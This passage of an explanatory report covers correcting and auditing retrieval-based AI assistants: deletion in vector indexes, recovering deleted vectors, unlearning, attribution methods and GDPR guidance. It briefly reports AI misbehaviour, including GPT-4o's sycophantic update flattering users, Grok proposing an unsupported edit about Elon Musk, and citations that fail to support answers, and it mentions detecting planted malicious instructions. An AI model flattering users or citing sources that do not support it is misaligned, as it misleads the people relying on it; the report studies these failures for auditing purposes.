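With retrieval off, the model gave the deleted answer after about 13 of 12,228 deletions (0.11%), so the weights contributed almost nothing. With retrieval on, whether it gave the deleted answer depended on what else the database held. The researchers used the model's original database and 12 they had built, in four designs.

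| Database | Correct before deletion | Correct after deletion, retrieval on |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 46% | 0.7% |
| Each fact stored once | 33% | 3.7% |
| Facts stored only under alternative names | 33% | 6.2% |
| Similar entries with different answers added | 46% | 7.2% |
| Other entries with the same answer added | 33% | 13.6% |

In the last design, deleting the entry for the capital of the United States left another entry that named Washington, D.C. as the country's seat of government. The model answered only 33% of the questions correctly before any deletion, so the 13.6% means that about two fifths as many correct answers remained (13.6 / 33 ≈ 0.41). The wording of the question mattered less, with averages between 6.1% and 9.9% for the six kinds of prompt tested.

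The result for the weights applies only to models designed to keep facts out of their weights. Ordinary assistants retain a great deal from training, and Lai and Huang's experiments showed that they sometimes answer from that knowledge rather than from a document. Any operator can still repeat the test. If the housing association's assistant mentions the ban with retrieval off, the model has learned it, and the new rule has to be in the input to override it. If the ban appears only with retrieval on, the curator should look for the handbook in the corpus.

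### Deletion inside the index

Deleting an entry from a vector index often leaves its vector in place. Many indexes are graphs that link each vector to some of its close neighbours, and a search follows these links towards the question's vector. Removing a vector would break the paths that run through it, so databases tend to use soft deletion, which keeps the entry in the graph but marks it so that searches don't return it.

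Culatana and Li (2026), in *Beyond Output Filtering*, tested deletion in Faiss, a widely used search library. They built an index of 114,516 vectors, marked 70% of them as deleted and ran the same searches in several ways. Faiss has a built-in counter for distance computations, which compare a question's vector with an entry's.

| Method | Distance computations | Deleted entries returned |
|---|---|---|
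| Search everything, then drop deleted entries from the results | 1,535,152 | None |
| Faiss's built-in filter | 1,535,152 | None |
| Rebuild the index from the remaining entries | 2,124,533 | None |

The filter did exactly as much work as a search that ignored the deletions until the end. The researchers replayed 100 of the searches and found that Faiss had scored at least one deleted entry in each. Only rebuilding the index prevented this.

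The rebuilt index needed more computations, even though it held less than a third of the entries. The figure in the table comes from a test that deleted entries from one region of the index, as when an operator removes a whole topic or source. When the deletions were random, the rebuilt index needed only 5% more computations than the old one. Rebuilding guarantees that searches no longer use the deleted data, but it doesn't necessarily reduce the computation they need.

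Rebuilding the index can also improve the results. Culatana and Li measured what share of the ten closest remaining entries each method found. All methods found about 99% when entries were deleted at random. When the deletions came from one region, the rebuilt index still found at least 97%, but Faiss's filter did much worse. The researchers had also designed a method that skips deleted entries and repairs the broken links. Faiss's filter trailed that method by 4.3 percentage points when half the entries were gone and by 42.2 points when 90% were. An operator that removes most of its documents on a subject should therefore rebuild the index, or searches may miss the documents that replaced them.

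Culatana and Li stress that outside users cannot exploit the scoring of deleted entries, because those entries never appear in the results. An auditor or the operator can observe the scoring. It matters mainly to an operator that has to prove it no longer processes someone's data, for example after a request under the legal right to erasure.

### Recovering text from deleted vectors

Someone with access to a database's stored files may be able to recover deleted vectors. Chakraborttii and colleagues put 5,000 short Wikipedia extracts into ChromaDB, a vector database, and deleted 500 through its normal interface. ChromaDB stopped returning them, but its files stayed the same size, and the researchers extracted all 500 vectors intact. The Faiss index they tested had no delete function. The files of a third system, Weaviate, grew after the deletion, which suggests that it also kept the vectors,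 though the researchers could not extract them.

The program Vec2Text can reconstruct some of the text a vector was made from. It guesses a text, compares the guess's vector with the target and revises the guess to bring the two closer. It recovered 46.4% of the places and 25.5% of the personal names from 98 deleted biographies of living people. It also recovered 49.9% of the surnames and 28.0% of the diagnoses from 1,000 artificial patient records, but no dates of birth.

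The artificial records were probably easier to reconstruct than real ones because software had generated them from standard patterns. On 100 real intensive-care notes, the program recovered almost nothing until the researchers adapted it to medical text. But the vectors were intact in every case, so an attacker could copy them now and wait for a better program.

Rebuilding the index removes deleted vectors from the current files but not from earlier backups. Chakraborttii and colleagues propose encrypting a person's vectors when that person asks for deletion and then destroying the key. This took 2.5 milliseconds for 500 vectors and reduced the recovery of personal details to zero. But search needs unencrypted vectors, so a backup from before the deletion would probably still be readable. An operator that promises deletion therefore needs an expiry date for its old backups.

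The researchers also describe a possible leak to ordinary users. In an index of 1,000 entries, searches took 34.8 microseconds after soft deletion and 33.3 after true deletion, so someone who timed searches might be able to tell which had happened. Culatana and Li's limit does not cover this case because it applies to users who see only the results. The evidence for a practical attack is weak, though. Internet delays vary by much more than 1.5 microseconds, which would usually hide the difference. Distance computations also fell by only 0.4%, which explains little of the 4.3% drop in time. Even a successful attack would reveal only how the operator had deleted an entry, not what it contained.

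### Grokipedia's stalled edits

Fast indexing doesn't fix an error if the source page stays wrong. Readers of Grokipedia cannot edit its articles and have to send suggestions for the model Grok to review. In the months after the launch in October 2025, the median suggestion got a decision in about three minutes. Then the decisions stopped. DiResta and Robertson (2026) discovered this after noticing suggestions that had waited more than six weeks, and reported it in *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone*.

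DiResta and Robertson first wondered whether Grok was avoiding sensitive subjects, so they suggested a simple update, that SpaceX had sold shares to the public on 12 June. Other users had already suggested it, and all the requests were still waiting. The pair then examined 34,519 pages with 225,496 suggested edits and found no decisions from the previous three months. On the article about ChatGPT, Grok had approved 12 edits on 24 April and none submitted after that date. In total, 13,002 suggestions were waiting.

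Spam does not explain the halt, since 97% of the suggestions were factual updates and the system had accepted 76.5% of them before April. Grokipedia was not changing its articles without showing the edits, either. DiResta and Robertson compared archived copies of about 480 pages from before and after 24 April and found that the text of every page was the same.

The public record of edits was also unreliable. Each suggestion was tied to a particular piece of text, and a mass rewrite in March appears to have broken those ties. The log then showed many accepted edits as rejected. For the actress Prunella Scales, nine of ten approved edits appeared as rejected, although the article seemed to include them. A contributor who checked the log would have thought a successful correction had failed.

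Grokipedia did not update its articles for about five months, until September 2026. During that time, a person with an error in their Grokipedia biography had no working way to correct it at the source, and an AI system that fetched the page again would still have received April's text. DiResta and Robertson cite a March analysis that counted about 356,000 citations of Grokipedia in AI answers, 1.4% of Wikipedia's 25 million.

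An operator can watch for outside sources that have stopped updating by recording when each one last changed. If a site that normally changes every few minutes stays the same for a week, the operator could rank it lower or add a warning to answers that rely on it. An unchanged page may still be current, so the check works best for sources with a known pattern of updates.

### Retracted papers

When a scientific journal retracts an article, it usually keeps the text online with a notice. Copies without the notice may remain on authors' websites or in a curator's collection, and other pages may still rely on the work. In *Source Wars and Bespoke Realities*, DiResta criticises Grokipedia's entry on vaccines and autism for giving prominence to people whose papers have been retracted.

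Models are poor at recognising retracted papers by themselves. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, gave three models without online search the titles and abstracts of 161 prominent retracted articles. OpenAI's GPT OSS 120B wrongly classified 82% as not retracted, Google's Gemma 3 27B 84% and DeepSeek R1 72B 88%. Even when a model identified a retraction, the reasons it gave were often wrong.

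The models rarely made the opposite mistake of labelling an unretracted article as retracted. Among 34,070 unretracted articles, Thelwall found 55 such errors when the models had the full text and 28 when they had only the title and abstract. However, model output that labels a paper as unretracted is very weak evidence that the paper still stands.

The test covers models without web access, and Thelwall notes that checking online could solve the problem. That works only if the assistant makes the check and the page it finds carries the retraction notice. Crossref, which registers identifiers for scholarly articles, publishes a free list of retractions, so the curator of a closed collection can check its papers against the list every night instead of relying on the model to look online. As with overruled court cases, labelling a retracted paper may be better than deleting it, because an assistant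 that can no longer retrieve the paper might answer from what it learned in training, which probably doesn't include the retraction.

### Correcting the model

If the error is in the model's weights, the quickest remedy may be to restore an earlier version. OpenAI did this after it finished releasing an update to GPT-4o on Friday 25 April 2025. The updated model was sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours.

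The correction took about four days, most of which OpenAI spent establishing that the update had failed. Restoring an earlier version of a model needs no new training, but it discards whatever the update had improved. It also works only if the earlier version lacks the error, so it could not fix an outdated fact that every version had learned.

Fine-tuning can correct errors that earlier versions also have, but it is slower. Chen and colleagues estimate that it takes days to weeks for a moderation classifier. The developer also has to prepare examples and check that the model still does everything else properly, because fine-tuning can damage general knowledge, as training a Llama model on survey data did.

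#### Editing single facts

Methods such as ROME and MEMIT are more selective. Raeesi and Roed describe them as finding where the weights store an association and changing it there. ROME changes one fact at a time, while MEMIT can change thousands at once. Computing the edit for one fact is quick compared with fine-tuning, but the developer still has to test and deploy the edited model.

Editing a model's weights to correct one fact may not correct related facts. If a developer changes the model's answer about who runs a company, the model may still name the previous chief executive's university when asked where the company's leader studied. Large numbers of edits can also damage unrelated abilities. Replacing a document in the retrieval corpus leaves the weights unchanged, so it doesn't damage other abilities, though the model may still combine the new document with old knowledge.

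#### Unlearning

Unlearning is meant to remove the influence of particular training data from a model. The most thorough method is to delete the data and retrain the model from scratch, which for a large model costs about as much as the original training and can take months.

Even retraining can go wrong if the developer reuses the old training set. Developers often remove near-duplicates before training, so the set depends on records it does not contain. In *Exact Unlearning After Data Curation*, Jayraj, Sahoo and Mittla (2026) illustrate this with three records, A, B and C. B resembles both A and C, but A and C do not resemble each other. Under the rule they study, an earlier record excludes any later one that resembles it, even if the earlier record is itself excluded. A therefore excludes B, B excludes C, and the model trains only on A.

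If someone then asks the developer to delete B, applying the rule again to the remaining records would add C to the training set, even though B was never in it. In a test on 1,001 questions from a technical forum, deleting one excluded record admitted another at 13 of the 51 similarity thresholds.

A record that enters because a similar one was deleted may repeat the same error. The same could happen in a retrieval collection if software removes near-duplicates before indexing. After deleting a document, a curator should check which documents the software then admits.

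To avoid the cost of fully retraining a model, developers can train it further to stop producing certain information. These unlearning methods can hide knowledge without removing it. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) made models unlearn a set of facts and then fine-tuned them on some of those facts. Accuracy on the remaining facts recovered to 88% of its original level, even though they could not be inferred from the ones used for fine-tuning. Raeesi and Roed, who reviewed research up to 2026, also conclude that traces of removed data are hard to eliminate completely.

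Recovering knowledge this way requires fine-tuning the model, which most users of a commercial assistant cannot do. The risk is greatest for open-weight models, because anyone can fine-tune them and the developer cannot recall copies that people have downloaded.

### Errors also arrive quickly

Retrieval is easy to correct because changes take effect quickly, but this also lets new mistakes reach answers quickly. When Grokipedia was reviewing suggestions within minutes, Grok was increasingly proposing changes as well as approving them. A Tow Center analysis reported in Columbia Journalism Review found that Grok made more than three quarters of the suggestions. On 31 January 2026, one day after the release of a new batch of files about Jeffrey Epstein, Grok suggested adding to Elon Musk's entry that the files had never mentioned him. Checking a claim like this takes a careful search of the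 files, and the process did not require a person to do one.

PolitiFact had earlier found that the new material in Grokipedia's articles often lacked support where they differed from Wikipedia's. The entry on the singer Feist was a copy of Wikipedia's with one added claim, that her father had died in May 2021, and the source cited for it was an article from 2017.

A closed collection has the same weakness. GOV.UK's publishing system sends the same notification for a page with the wrong fee as for a correction. An operator can hold new text back until someone has checked it, but this also delays accurate updates.

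Suppose the housing association makes 100 updates a year, and two contain mistakes that each last ten days before a tenant reports them. Publishing every update immediately then leads to 20 days of wrong answers (2 × 10). A one-day check that catches both mistakes would prevent those 20 days but keep outdated text in use for 98 extra days, one for each accurate update. The check is worthwhile only if a day with a new mistake does at least about five times as much harm as a day with outdated text (98 / 20 = 4.9).

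The right balance between speed and checking depends on the document. A mistake about who qualifies for an assistance dog permit could lead to a blind tenant losing their home, while a mistake about bin collection is a nuisance. The association could have a second person check every change to eligibility rules, publish other changes immediately, and correct known errors before making other updates. It should also keep the previous version of the collection so it can restore the old text within minutes if an update goes wrong.

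## Tracing an answer to its sources

Before the housing association can correct a wrong answer, it has to find the document that caused it. Attribution means identifying which documents caused a given part of an answer. An auditor with full access to a retrieval system can use five records, but outsiders can see only some of them.

| Record | What it can show | Can outsiders see it? |
|---|---|---|
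| Document list | Whether the system could have retrieved a document | Sometimes for closed collections, rarely for web indexes |
| Version history | What a document said on the day of the answer | Partly, through public archives of web pages |
| Query log | What the system searched for | Only in products that display their searches |
| Retrieved passages | What the model read | Rarely in full |
| Citations | Which sources the answer credited | Yes, in their own conversations |

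Suppose a tenant complains that the assistant told her in March she could not keep a dog, although the association had already adopted the 2026 rule. If the version history shows that nobody had added the new rule by then, the collection was out of date. If the rule was in the collection but not among the retrieved passages, the search failed. If the model received the rule and still gave the wrong answer, the model failed, perhaps because it had also received the 2019 ban. The answer could cite the ban in all three cases, so the tenant can't tell from it what went wrong.

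### Deleting a passage and generating again

The records show what the model received, but not which passages affected its answer. To find out, an auditor can delete a passage from the model's input, generate the answer again and measure the change. Patel, Zhou and Fanti (2025), in *MaxShapley*, write the effect of passage i as:

effect of i = U(all passages) − U(all passages except i)

U is a score for the answer, such as how much of the original answer it preserves. The auditor has to delete the passage from the input rather than from the collection, because otherwise the next passage in the ranking takes its place and the result mixes the effects of both.

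This method fails when two passages say the same thing. Suppose the model received the 2019 ban, a handbook page repeating it, and the permit rule, and answered, "No, but you can apply for a permit for an assistance dog." The auditor gives each new answer 60 points for stating the ban and 40 for mentioning the permit.

| Passages in the input | New answer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| All three | No, but you can apply for a permit. | 100 |
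| All except the ban | No, but you can apply for a permit. | 100 |
| All except the handbook | No, but you can apply for a permit. | 100 |
| All except the permit rule | No. | 60 |
| Permit rule only | You can apply for a permit. | 40 |
| None | I don't know. | 0 |

The ban and the handbook each have an effect of 100 − 100 = 0. The permit rule's effect is 100 − 60 = 40, which leaves 60 points unexplained. An auditor might conclude that neither copy of the ban mattered, although deleting both would remove the ban from the answer. *An Economic Solution to Copyright Challenges of Generative AI* (2024) describes the same flaw, which could deny royalties to two owners of nearly identical training data, and recommends the Shapley value instead.

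The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a joint result among the contributors. To apply it to retrieved passages, the auditor adds them one at a time, credits each with the increase in the score, and averages each passage's credit over every possible order.

| Order of adding | Ban | Handbook | Permit rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban, handbook, permit rule | 60 | 0 | 40 |
| Ban, permit rule, handbook | 60 | 0 | 40 |
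| Handbook, ban, permit rule | 0 | 60 | 40 |
| Handbook, permit rule, ban | 0 | 60 | 40 |
| Permit rule, ban, handbook | 60 | 0 | 40 |
| Permit rule, handbook, ban | 0 | 60 | 40 |
| Average | 30 | 30 | 40 |

The two copies now share the credit for the ban, and the averages add up to 100. For m passages, the general formula is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (m − |S| − 1)! / m! ] × (U(S ∪ {i}) − U(S))

The sum covers every subset S that does not contain passage i. The factor in square brackets is the fraction of orderings in which exactly the passages in S come before i.

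The calculation needs a score for each of the 2ᵐ subsets of m passages. Three passages therefore require 8 answers, and ten require 1,024. Deleting ten passages one at a time requires only 11, including the original. At OpenAI's maximum of 50 search results, the number of subsets exceeds a quadrillion. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) therefore limits the exact calculation to small numbers of documents. It also warns against the simplifying assumption that documents are independent, because those retrieved for the same question tend to overlap.

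Scoring the new answers adds another source of error. Patel and colleagues had a language model grade two answers that meant the same to human readers, and the average grades were 0.3 and 1.0. A change in the score may come from the wording of the new answer rather than from the missing passage.

### Cheaper ways to assign credit

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, avoided both generating and grading new answers. Their method works in four steps:

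1. It splits the model's input into sentences and deletes random subsets of them.
2. After each deletion, it computes the probability that the model would still generate the original statement.
3. It fits a linear equation that predicts this probability, on a rescaled axis, from which sentences are present. A penalty sets most weights to zero, because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences.
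4. It uses the remaining weights as the sentences' scores.

In one example, 32 random deletions were enough for an input of 98 sentences. But the linear equation is an approximation, and duplicate passages can make it less accurate. Fitted without the penalty to all eight scores in the housing example, it would give the same 30, 30 and 40 points as the Shapley value. If a third passage also stated the ban, each copy would get 15 points instead of 20, leaving 15 of the ban's 60 points unassigned.

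Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested the method on news summaries and two sets of questions, using two small models, Llama 3 8B and Phi-3-mini. It matched or beat alternatives such as deleting one sentence at a time or measuring how similar each sentence was in meaning to the answer. It also ranked a planted malicious instruction as the most influential part of the input more than 95% of the time, so operators could use it to look for poisoned documents.

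Later methods reduce the computation further. *AttriBoT* (2024) approximates one-at-a-time deletion by substituting a smaller model and discarding unpromising passages early. This is faster but somewhat less accurate. MaxShapley, by Patel and colleagues, needs only the question, the passages and the finished answer. A language model splits the answer into key points and scores how well each passage supports each point. If two passages score 0.9 and 0.6 for the same point, they split credit for the first 0.6 equally and the higher-scoring passage gets the remaining 0.3, so their credit is 0.6 and 0.3.

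On about 100 questions that required combining facts, the passages MaxShapley picked as relevant had a Jaccard similarity of 0.88 with those human annotators picked. MaxShapley used 5.4% of the tokens that the full Shapley calculation used. Each question came with only six passages, so the test is weak evidence of how the method would perform on long agent runs that read dozens of pages.

The saving has a drawback, because MaxShapley measures how much a passage supports an answer, not how much it caused the answer, a distinction drawn by Cohen-Wang and colleagues. If a model misreads a passage, the passage caused the error but does not support it, so only deletion is likely to find it. Conversely, if a model answers from parametric knowledge and ignores a passage that happens to agree, MaxShapley would still credit that passage. MaxShapley was designed for paying publishers, and its scores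 are better suited to that than to diagnosing errors.

Duplicates also complicate testing these methods. *One Fact, Many Places* (2026) points out that a long document often states a fact in several places, but many tests accept only one of them, so a method that finds another equally good place is marked wrong.

### Pages read but not cited

Most users rely on the citations an assistant displays, but these can omit much of what it read. *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results* (Strauss, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared the pages in search logs with the pages cited in 13,929 answers from March and April 2025.

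| | GPT-4o | Gemini | Perplexity Sonar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median pages in the log | 2 | 4 | 10 |
| Median pages cited | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| Answers without citations | 25% | 92% | 11% |

These products have changed since, so the percentages are a poor guide to current ones. But the GPT-4o column illustrates a lasting problem with logs. The model seems to have credited everything it read, but 7% of its citations were to pages missing from its log. In limited testing, OpenAI's interface also showed many more visits than the log did. Strauss and colleagues think OpenAI probably removed uncited pages from the log before releasing it. Trimming a log this way can make a company look more transparent than one that discloses everything.

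A model may leave a page uncited because it found nothing useful there. Strauss and colleagues assumed that every page in a log was relevant, so they may have overstated how much uncited material the answers used. But some of the gap between pages read and pages cited comes from design. When two models answered the same question, each extra page read led to between 0.19 and 0.45 extra citations, depending on the model.

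Citations were still incomplete in 2026. In the study that tested an exclusion list, the Global Disinformation Index found that Claude Sonnet 5 searched the web in two ways, only one of which produced citations. The researchers had to read the answers to work out which sources the model had used. This method fails when an answer repeats a claim without naming its source.

Some answers have no citations. Tannenbaum put 16 questions to a version of ChatGPT with web search, ten times each. Four never produced a citation, yet the answers could still name established brands. An outsider can't tell whether those names came from training or from an uncited page.

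The number of citations is also a poor guide to each source's influence. In the data Zhang and colleagues analysed, ChatGPT cited an average of 6.9 sources per prompt and Perplexity 16.4. But the pages ChatGPT cited averaged 0.27 on a scale of influence up to 1, compared with 0.06 for Perplexity's. The scale combines how often and how early an answer refers to a page with how much wording the two share. Each source accounts for more of an answer that has fewer sources, which probably explains part of the difference. The researchers used this indirect measure because they had no access to the systems' retrieval records.

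### Citations that do not support the answer

A displayed citation can also point to a page that does not support the sentence citing it. In *Verified Misguidance*, Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026) put 11,200 real questions from 28 online communities to ten models from five companies. They fetched the cited pages and had GPT-4o-mini compare each page with the sentence that cited it.

Of 761,495 citations, 30.6% failed the support check, with rates from 12.3% to 44.9% depending on the model. Most citations were either fully supported or not supported at all, and few were partial distortions. In a separate check, 27.1% of citations used an unsuitable type of source, such as a personal blog for a medical question. Only 8.0% of GPT-5's citations used unsuitable sources, but 42.3% failed the support check. For a Claude Haiku model, the figures were 30.1% and 12.3%. An auditor who checked only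 the suitability of sources would therefore have preferred GPT-5, although its citations failed the support check more than three times as often.

The judge agreed well with human annotators on samples of 200 items, but the researchers could fetch only 58.3% of the distinct pages cited. Seo and colleagues argue that their failure rates are too low because the missing pages were mostly from forums. That is plausible for the rate of unsuitable sources, but a forum page can support a sentence as well as any other, so the rate of unsupported sentences may not be too low. Some pages may also have changed between the model's search and the check.

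Another audit gave a much lower figure. According to the survey *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), Xu and colleagues judged about 11% of 98,020 individual claims to be insufficiently supported. The unit counted may explain part of the difference. If a sentence cites three pages and only one supports it, counting citations could give two failures, while counting claims would give none.

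Whether a citation supports a claim also depends on which text the auditor checks. Some systems shorten documents before the model reads them. Mody (2026), in *The Attribution-Compression Frontier in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested a system that replaced documents with short summaries. The citations had a precision of 0.86 when checked against the summaries, but 0.12 when checked against the original passages. Software did both the matching and the scoring, without calibration by human reviewers, so the exact gap is uncertain. The result still suggests that a summary can introduce or blur a claim before the answering model sees it. An auditor needs both the original document and the summary to locate such an error.

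### Looking for a source in the training data

If an answer did not come from retrieved text, an auditor has to look for its origin in the training data. The simplest method is to search that data for the same words. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes such a search for the OLMo models of the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes their full training data. The data for the largest model tested contains 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens.

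The software keeps an alphabetical index of every position in the training text. For each point in the answer, it finds the longest phrase starting there that also appears in the training text. It keeps the longest and rarest matches and displays up to ten documents for each. Tracing an answer took 4.5 seconds on average. For example, a user who sees a sentence about the Space Needle can find documents with the same wording and check what else they contain.

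Liu and colleagues warn that a match doesn't prove where the model learned something and shouldn't be read as a citation. A common phrase may appear in thousands of documents, and the model may have learned the fact from one that words it differently. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) points out that OLMoTrace's display can also mislead, because it merges overlapping matches into longer phrases that may not appear in full anywhere in the data. The paper describes a newer tool, SimpleTrace, which also looks up the whole answer.

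Small edits can hide a source from this kind of search. In code, renaming the variables breaks a long match into short fragments that many documents share. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) found that OLMoTrace often no longer ranked the true source first after such renaming. A method that compares sets of small fragments performed much better.

Text matching works even less well for value judgements. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) applied OLMoTrace to moral judgements by an OLMo model. Of the tokens that matched training text, 86% were in the model's reasoning, 12% in its explanation and only about 1% in its decision. The decision's share is probably small partly because a decision takes few words. Those few words also give a text search very little to match, so an auditor cannot use the search to learn why the model chose one side.

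#### Estimating influence

Influence functions are meant to estimate cause. They approximate how an answer would change if developers retrained the model without a given example:

influence = gₐᵀ H⁻¹ gₜ

Here gₜ is the gradient for the training example, which lists how the model's error on that example changes as each weight changes, and gₐ is the gradient for the answer. The matrix H describes how the gradient of the training error changes as the weights change. A high result suggests that training on the example made the answer more likely.

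A gradient has as many numbers as the model has weights, so storing one for every training example is impractical. In *LoRIF*, Li, Le and colleagues (2026) compress the gradients. They applied the method to a model with 70 billion parameters and 3.8 million fine-tuning examples. The more accurate of two versions stored the compressed gradients in about 1.4 terabytes and took 14 minutes to score all the examples against 1,000 answers.

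To check such estimates, researchers have to remove training examples and retrain the model. Li and colleagues did this with GPT-2 small, which has 124 million parameters, using 1,024 training examples. They removed 50 examples one at a time and repeated the training for each removal from 50 random starting points, which implies at least 2,500 training runs. The rank correlation between estimated and measured effects was 0.40, where 1 would be a perfect match. The estimates can therefore narrow down a search, but they are weak evidence that any particular example caused an answer.

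Repeated retraining is not feasible for the 70-billion-parameter model, so the researchers used a check that needs less compute. Their large tests covered only fine-tuning data, a tiny part of what a model learns from. With retrieval, an auditor who doubts an estimate can delete the retrieved passage and rerun the model within seconds.

#### Commercial models

Outsiders cannot apply these methods to most commercial models, mainly because they lack access. Text matching needs the complete training data, and influence functions need the weights as well, but the companies withhold both. ContextCite needs token probabilities, which outsiders often cannot get. The developer has all of this and could run the same searches internally.

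In *Fast Training Dataset Attribution via In-Context Learning*, Fotouhi, Bahadori and colleagues (2024) tried to work around the lack of access by giving a model passages from a dataset and measuring how much its answers changed. Little change suggested that the model already knew the material. GPT-4 scored 0.59 for a well-known set of questions and 0.11 for facts about the 2024 Olympics, which it could not have learned in training. But it also scored 0.36 for an altered version of the well-known set that no model had seen, which they attribute to the resemblance between the two sets. The method could therefore suggest that a company had trained a model on a document when the model had only learned from similar ones.

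The remaining method is behavioural evaluation, which judges a model only by its answers. Kim and colleagues, for example, tested political lean without supplying documents. Such evaluations need no access to the weights and are the most practical check on a commercial model, but they cannot identify the training document responsible for an answer.

### The record needed to replay an answer

An auditor cannot reconstruct an old answer by asking the question again, because the cited sources can vary from run to run, as *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility* (2026) stresses. Months later, the documents, the index and the model may have changed too.

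Strauss and colleagues propose that companies attach a relevance score and a stable identifier to every page a system retrieves, and pass both on with the answer. The identifier is typically a hash, a short code computed from a piece of data. Existing logging tools can record both items. But if the hash is computed from the page's address, it stays the same when the publisher rewrites the page. Hashing the text instead would reveal the change, but nobody could recover the old text from the hash, so an operator that wants to replay answers has to keep the text too.

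| What to keep | Why an auditor needs it |
|---|---|
| The question, the earlier conversation and the time | The same words can lead to different searches |
| Every search query, with its filters and results | An agent may search several times |
| The exact text the model read, in order, including summaries | The original document may say something else |
| The instructions, model version and settings | One changed line can alter how far a model follows its documents |
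| The answer as the user saw it, with its citations | A new run may produce a different one |
| Dated versions of every document, and of the embedder and index settings | They show what the search could have found but did not |

For the last item, the association can rebuild the collection as it stood on any date if it records when each version of a document entered and left the index. It does not need to save a full copy every night. The model is harder to preserve because its provider may retire it. If that happens, the auditor can no longer regenerate the answer but can still check whether the passages supported it.

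*AgenticFinBench* (2026) uses a similar record to audit answers by financial agents. The auditing model receives the saved answer, the question and its date, a fixed list of claims, and the complete original log. It judges separately whether the log supports each claim and whether the claim is true. If a chatbot repeated a wrong fee from an official page, the claim would pass the first check and fail the second, so the operator would know to correct the page rather than the model.

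*Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* (2026), which compared systems that carry out research, gives some evidence of what happens without such a record. Auditors could not verify 7.2% of the selected records from XCIENTIST, which keeps its evidence, compared with 41.8% to 58.6% for the other systems. A wider search for evidence on 172 unverifiable records from the other systems found that 113 were sound, 34 had strayed from their evidence and 25 remained unresolved. Missing records had hidden real errors, but they had also made more sound claims look doubtful. The proportions may differ for assistants that answer questions.

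Storing passages takes little space. Ten passages of 800 tokens come to about 32 kilobytes at four characters per token. At that size, the passages retrieved for all 23,838 questions in GOV.UK Chat's first pilot would take up less than a gigabyte.

Privacy is a more serious difficulty. Users may include details of their health or debts in a question, and a log can preserve a passage that the operator has promised to delete. The operator can restrict access to the log and set an expiry date no earlier than the deadline for complaints. If it has to delete a passage sooner, it can keep a hash of the text so that an auditor can still verify a copy supplied by someone else. Keeping a hash is unsafe for very short texts, such as a name and date of birth, because an attacker could hash likely combinations until one matched.

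## Who answers for the collection

A full log can help an auditor find the cause of a wrong answer, but someone still has to correct the error and pay for any harm. Five parties may be responsible: the document's author, its publisher, the company that runs the index, the model's developer and the organisation that offers the assistant.

Suppose the housing association adds web search to its assistant. A tenant asks whether Lena Brandt, a self-employed heating engineer, is reliable. The assistant replies that a court convicted her of fraud in 2024 and cites a local newspaper. No court has ever convicted her of anything, but several tenants cancel their repairs. The false answer could have come about in at least five ways:

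| What went wrong | Who can best correct it |
|---|---|
| A reporter misunderstood the verdict | The reporter, as author |
| The newspaper learned of the mistake but left the article unchanged | The newspaper, as publisher |
| The newspaper corrected the article, but the search company kept supplying the old text | The search company, as index operator |
| The article was about a different engineer, Lena Brand, and the model confused the two | The model's developer, with help from the association |
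| The association had saved the old article in its own collection | The association, as the deploying organisation |

Brandt sees only the answer, so she can't tell which of these happened. She will probably complain to the association first, because its name is on the assistant.

### The German guidance on RAG

In October 2025, the Datenschutzkonferenz, the joint conference of Germany's data protection authorities, assessed RAG under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's law on personal data. The conference found that operators have much more control over documents than over what a model has learned. Its guidance is not legislation, but its members enforce the GDPR in Germany.

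| Task | Documents and vector database | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, delete or disclose a person's data | Usually possible | Largely unsolved |
| Limit information to certain users | Possible with access roles | Not possible |
| Explain an answer | The operator can list the passages supplied | Very difficult |

Because it has this control, the operator must regularly check that its documents are accurate, current and complete, and should remove or anonymise personal data that it doesn't need. If the association saved the article about Brandt, it can't defend itself by pointing out that a newspaper wrote it.

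An operator that uses outside sources must check that it may lawfully use the data and that the data are suitable and correct. According to the guidance, web search regularly fails to meet these requirements. The authorities don't prohibit it, but they say an operator may have to rank its own documents above external ones. The association cannot check every page in advance, so adding web search weakens both its legal position and its control over the answers.

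Brandt can ask the association what its documents, index, prompts and outputs contain about her, and have it correct or delete false information. The GDPR normally gives the association one month to respond. Under a 2014 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice, she can also ask a search company to remove certain results for her name, even if the newspaper keeps the article online. Her data protection rights against the newspaper are weaker, because the law makes exceptions for journalism.

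The guidance may overstate how well deletion works. It describes database entries as directly addressable, so that an operator can delete a particular person's data, but Chakraborttii and colleagues recovered every vector they had deleted from one database. The association should therefore ask its supplier what deletion does to the stored files.

If the false conviction comes from the model's weights, the association will need the provider's help. The Bavarian data protection commissioner advises public bodies to secure such help by contract. BayLfD's *Anbindung eines RAG-Subsystems an ein KI-System mit Sprachmodell* also warns that vectors usually remain personal data, and that Word and PDF files regularly contain their authors' names in hidden metadata, so even the association's notice about the bins may contain personal data.

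Retrieval can also create a new problem when the model combines documents with information from its training. Suppose the collection lists Brandt as a contractor, and the training data included a fraudster with a similar name. The model could link the two. The German authorities warn that such links can breach the rule that organisations use personal data only for a defined purpose, and that the output might not show that the model made the link.

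#### Models trained unlawfully

Adding retrieval does not make unlawful training lawful, and an organisation that wants to use an unlawfully trained model still faces demanding conditions. But retrieval can reduce some of the risks. Because the documents supply the facts, the association may be able to use a smaller model that has memorised less personal data, and run it on its own computers. The authorities accept retrieval as one possible safeguard among several, to be judged case by case.

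A small housing association has few ways to judge how a developer trained its model. It depends on the developer's documents, and the developer may not answer the questions that matter. When it announced the guidance, the Datenschutzkonferenz (2025) acknowledged that operators still have difficulty ensuring transparency and people's rights across the whole system.

### Does the AI Act cover a retrieval corpus?

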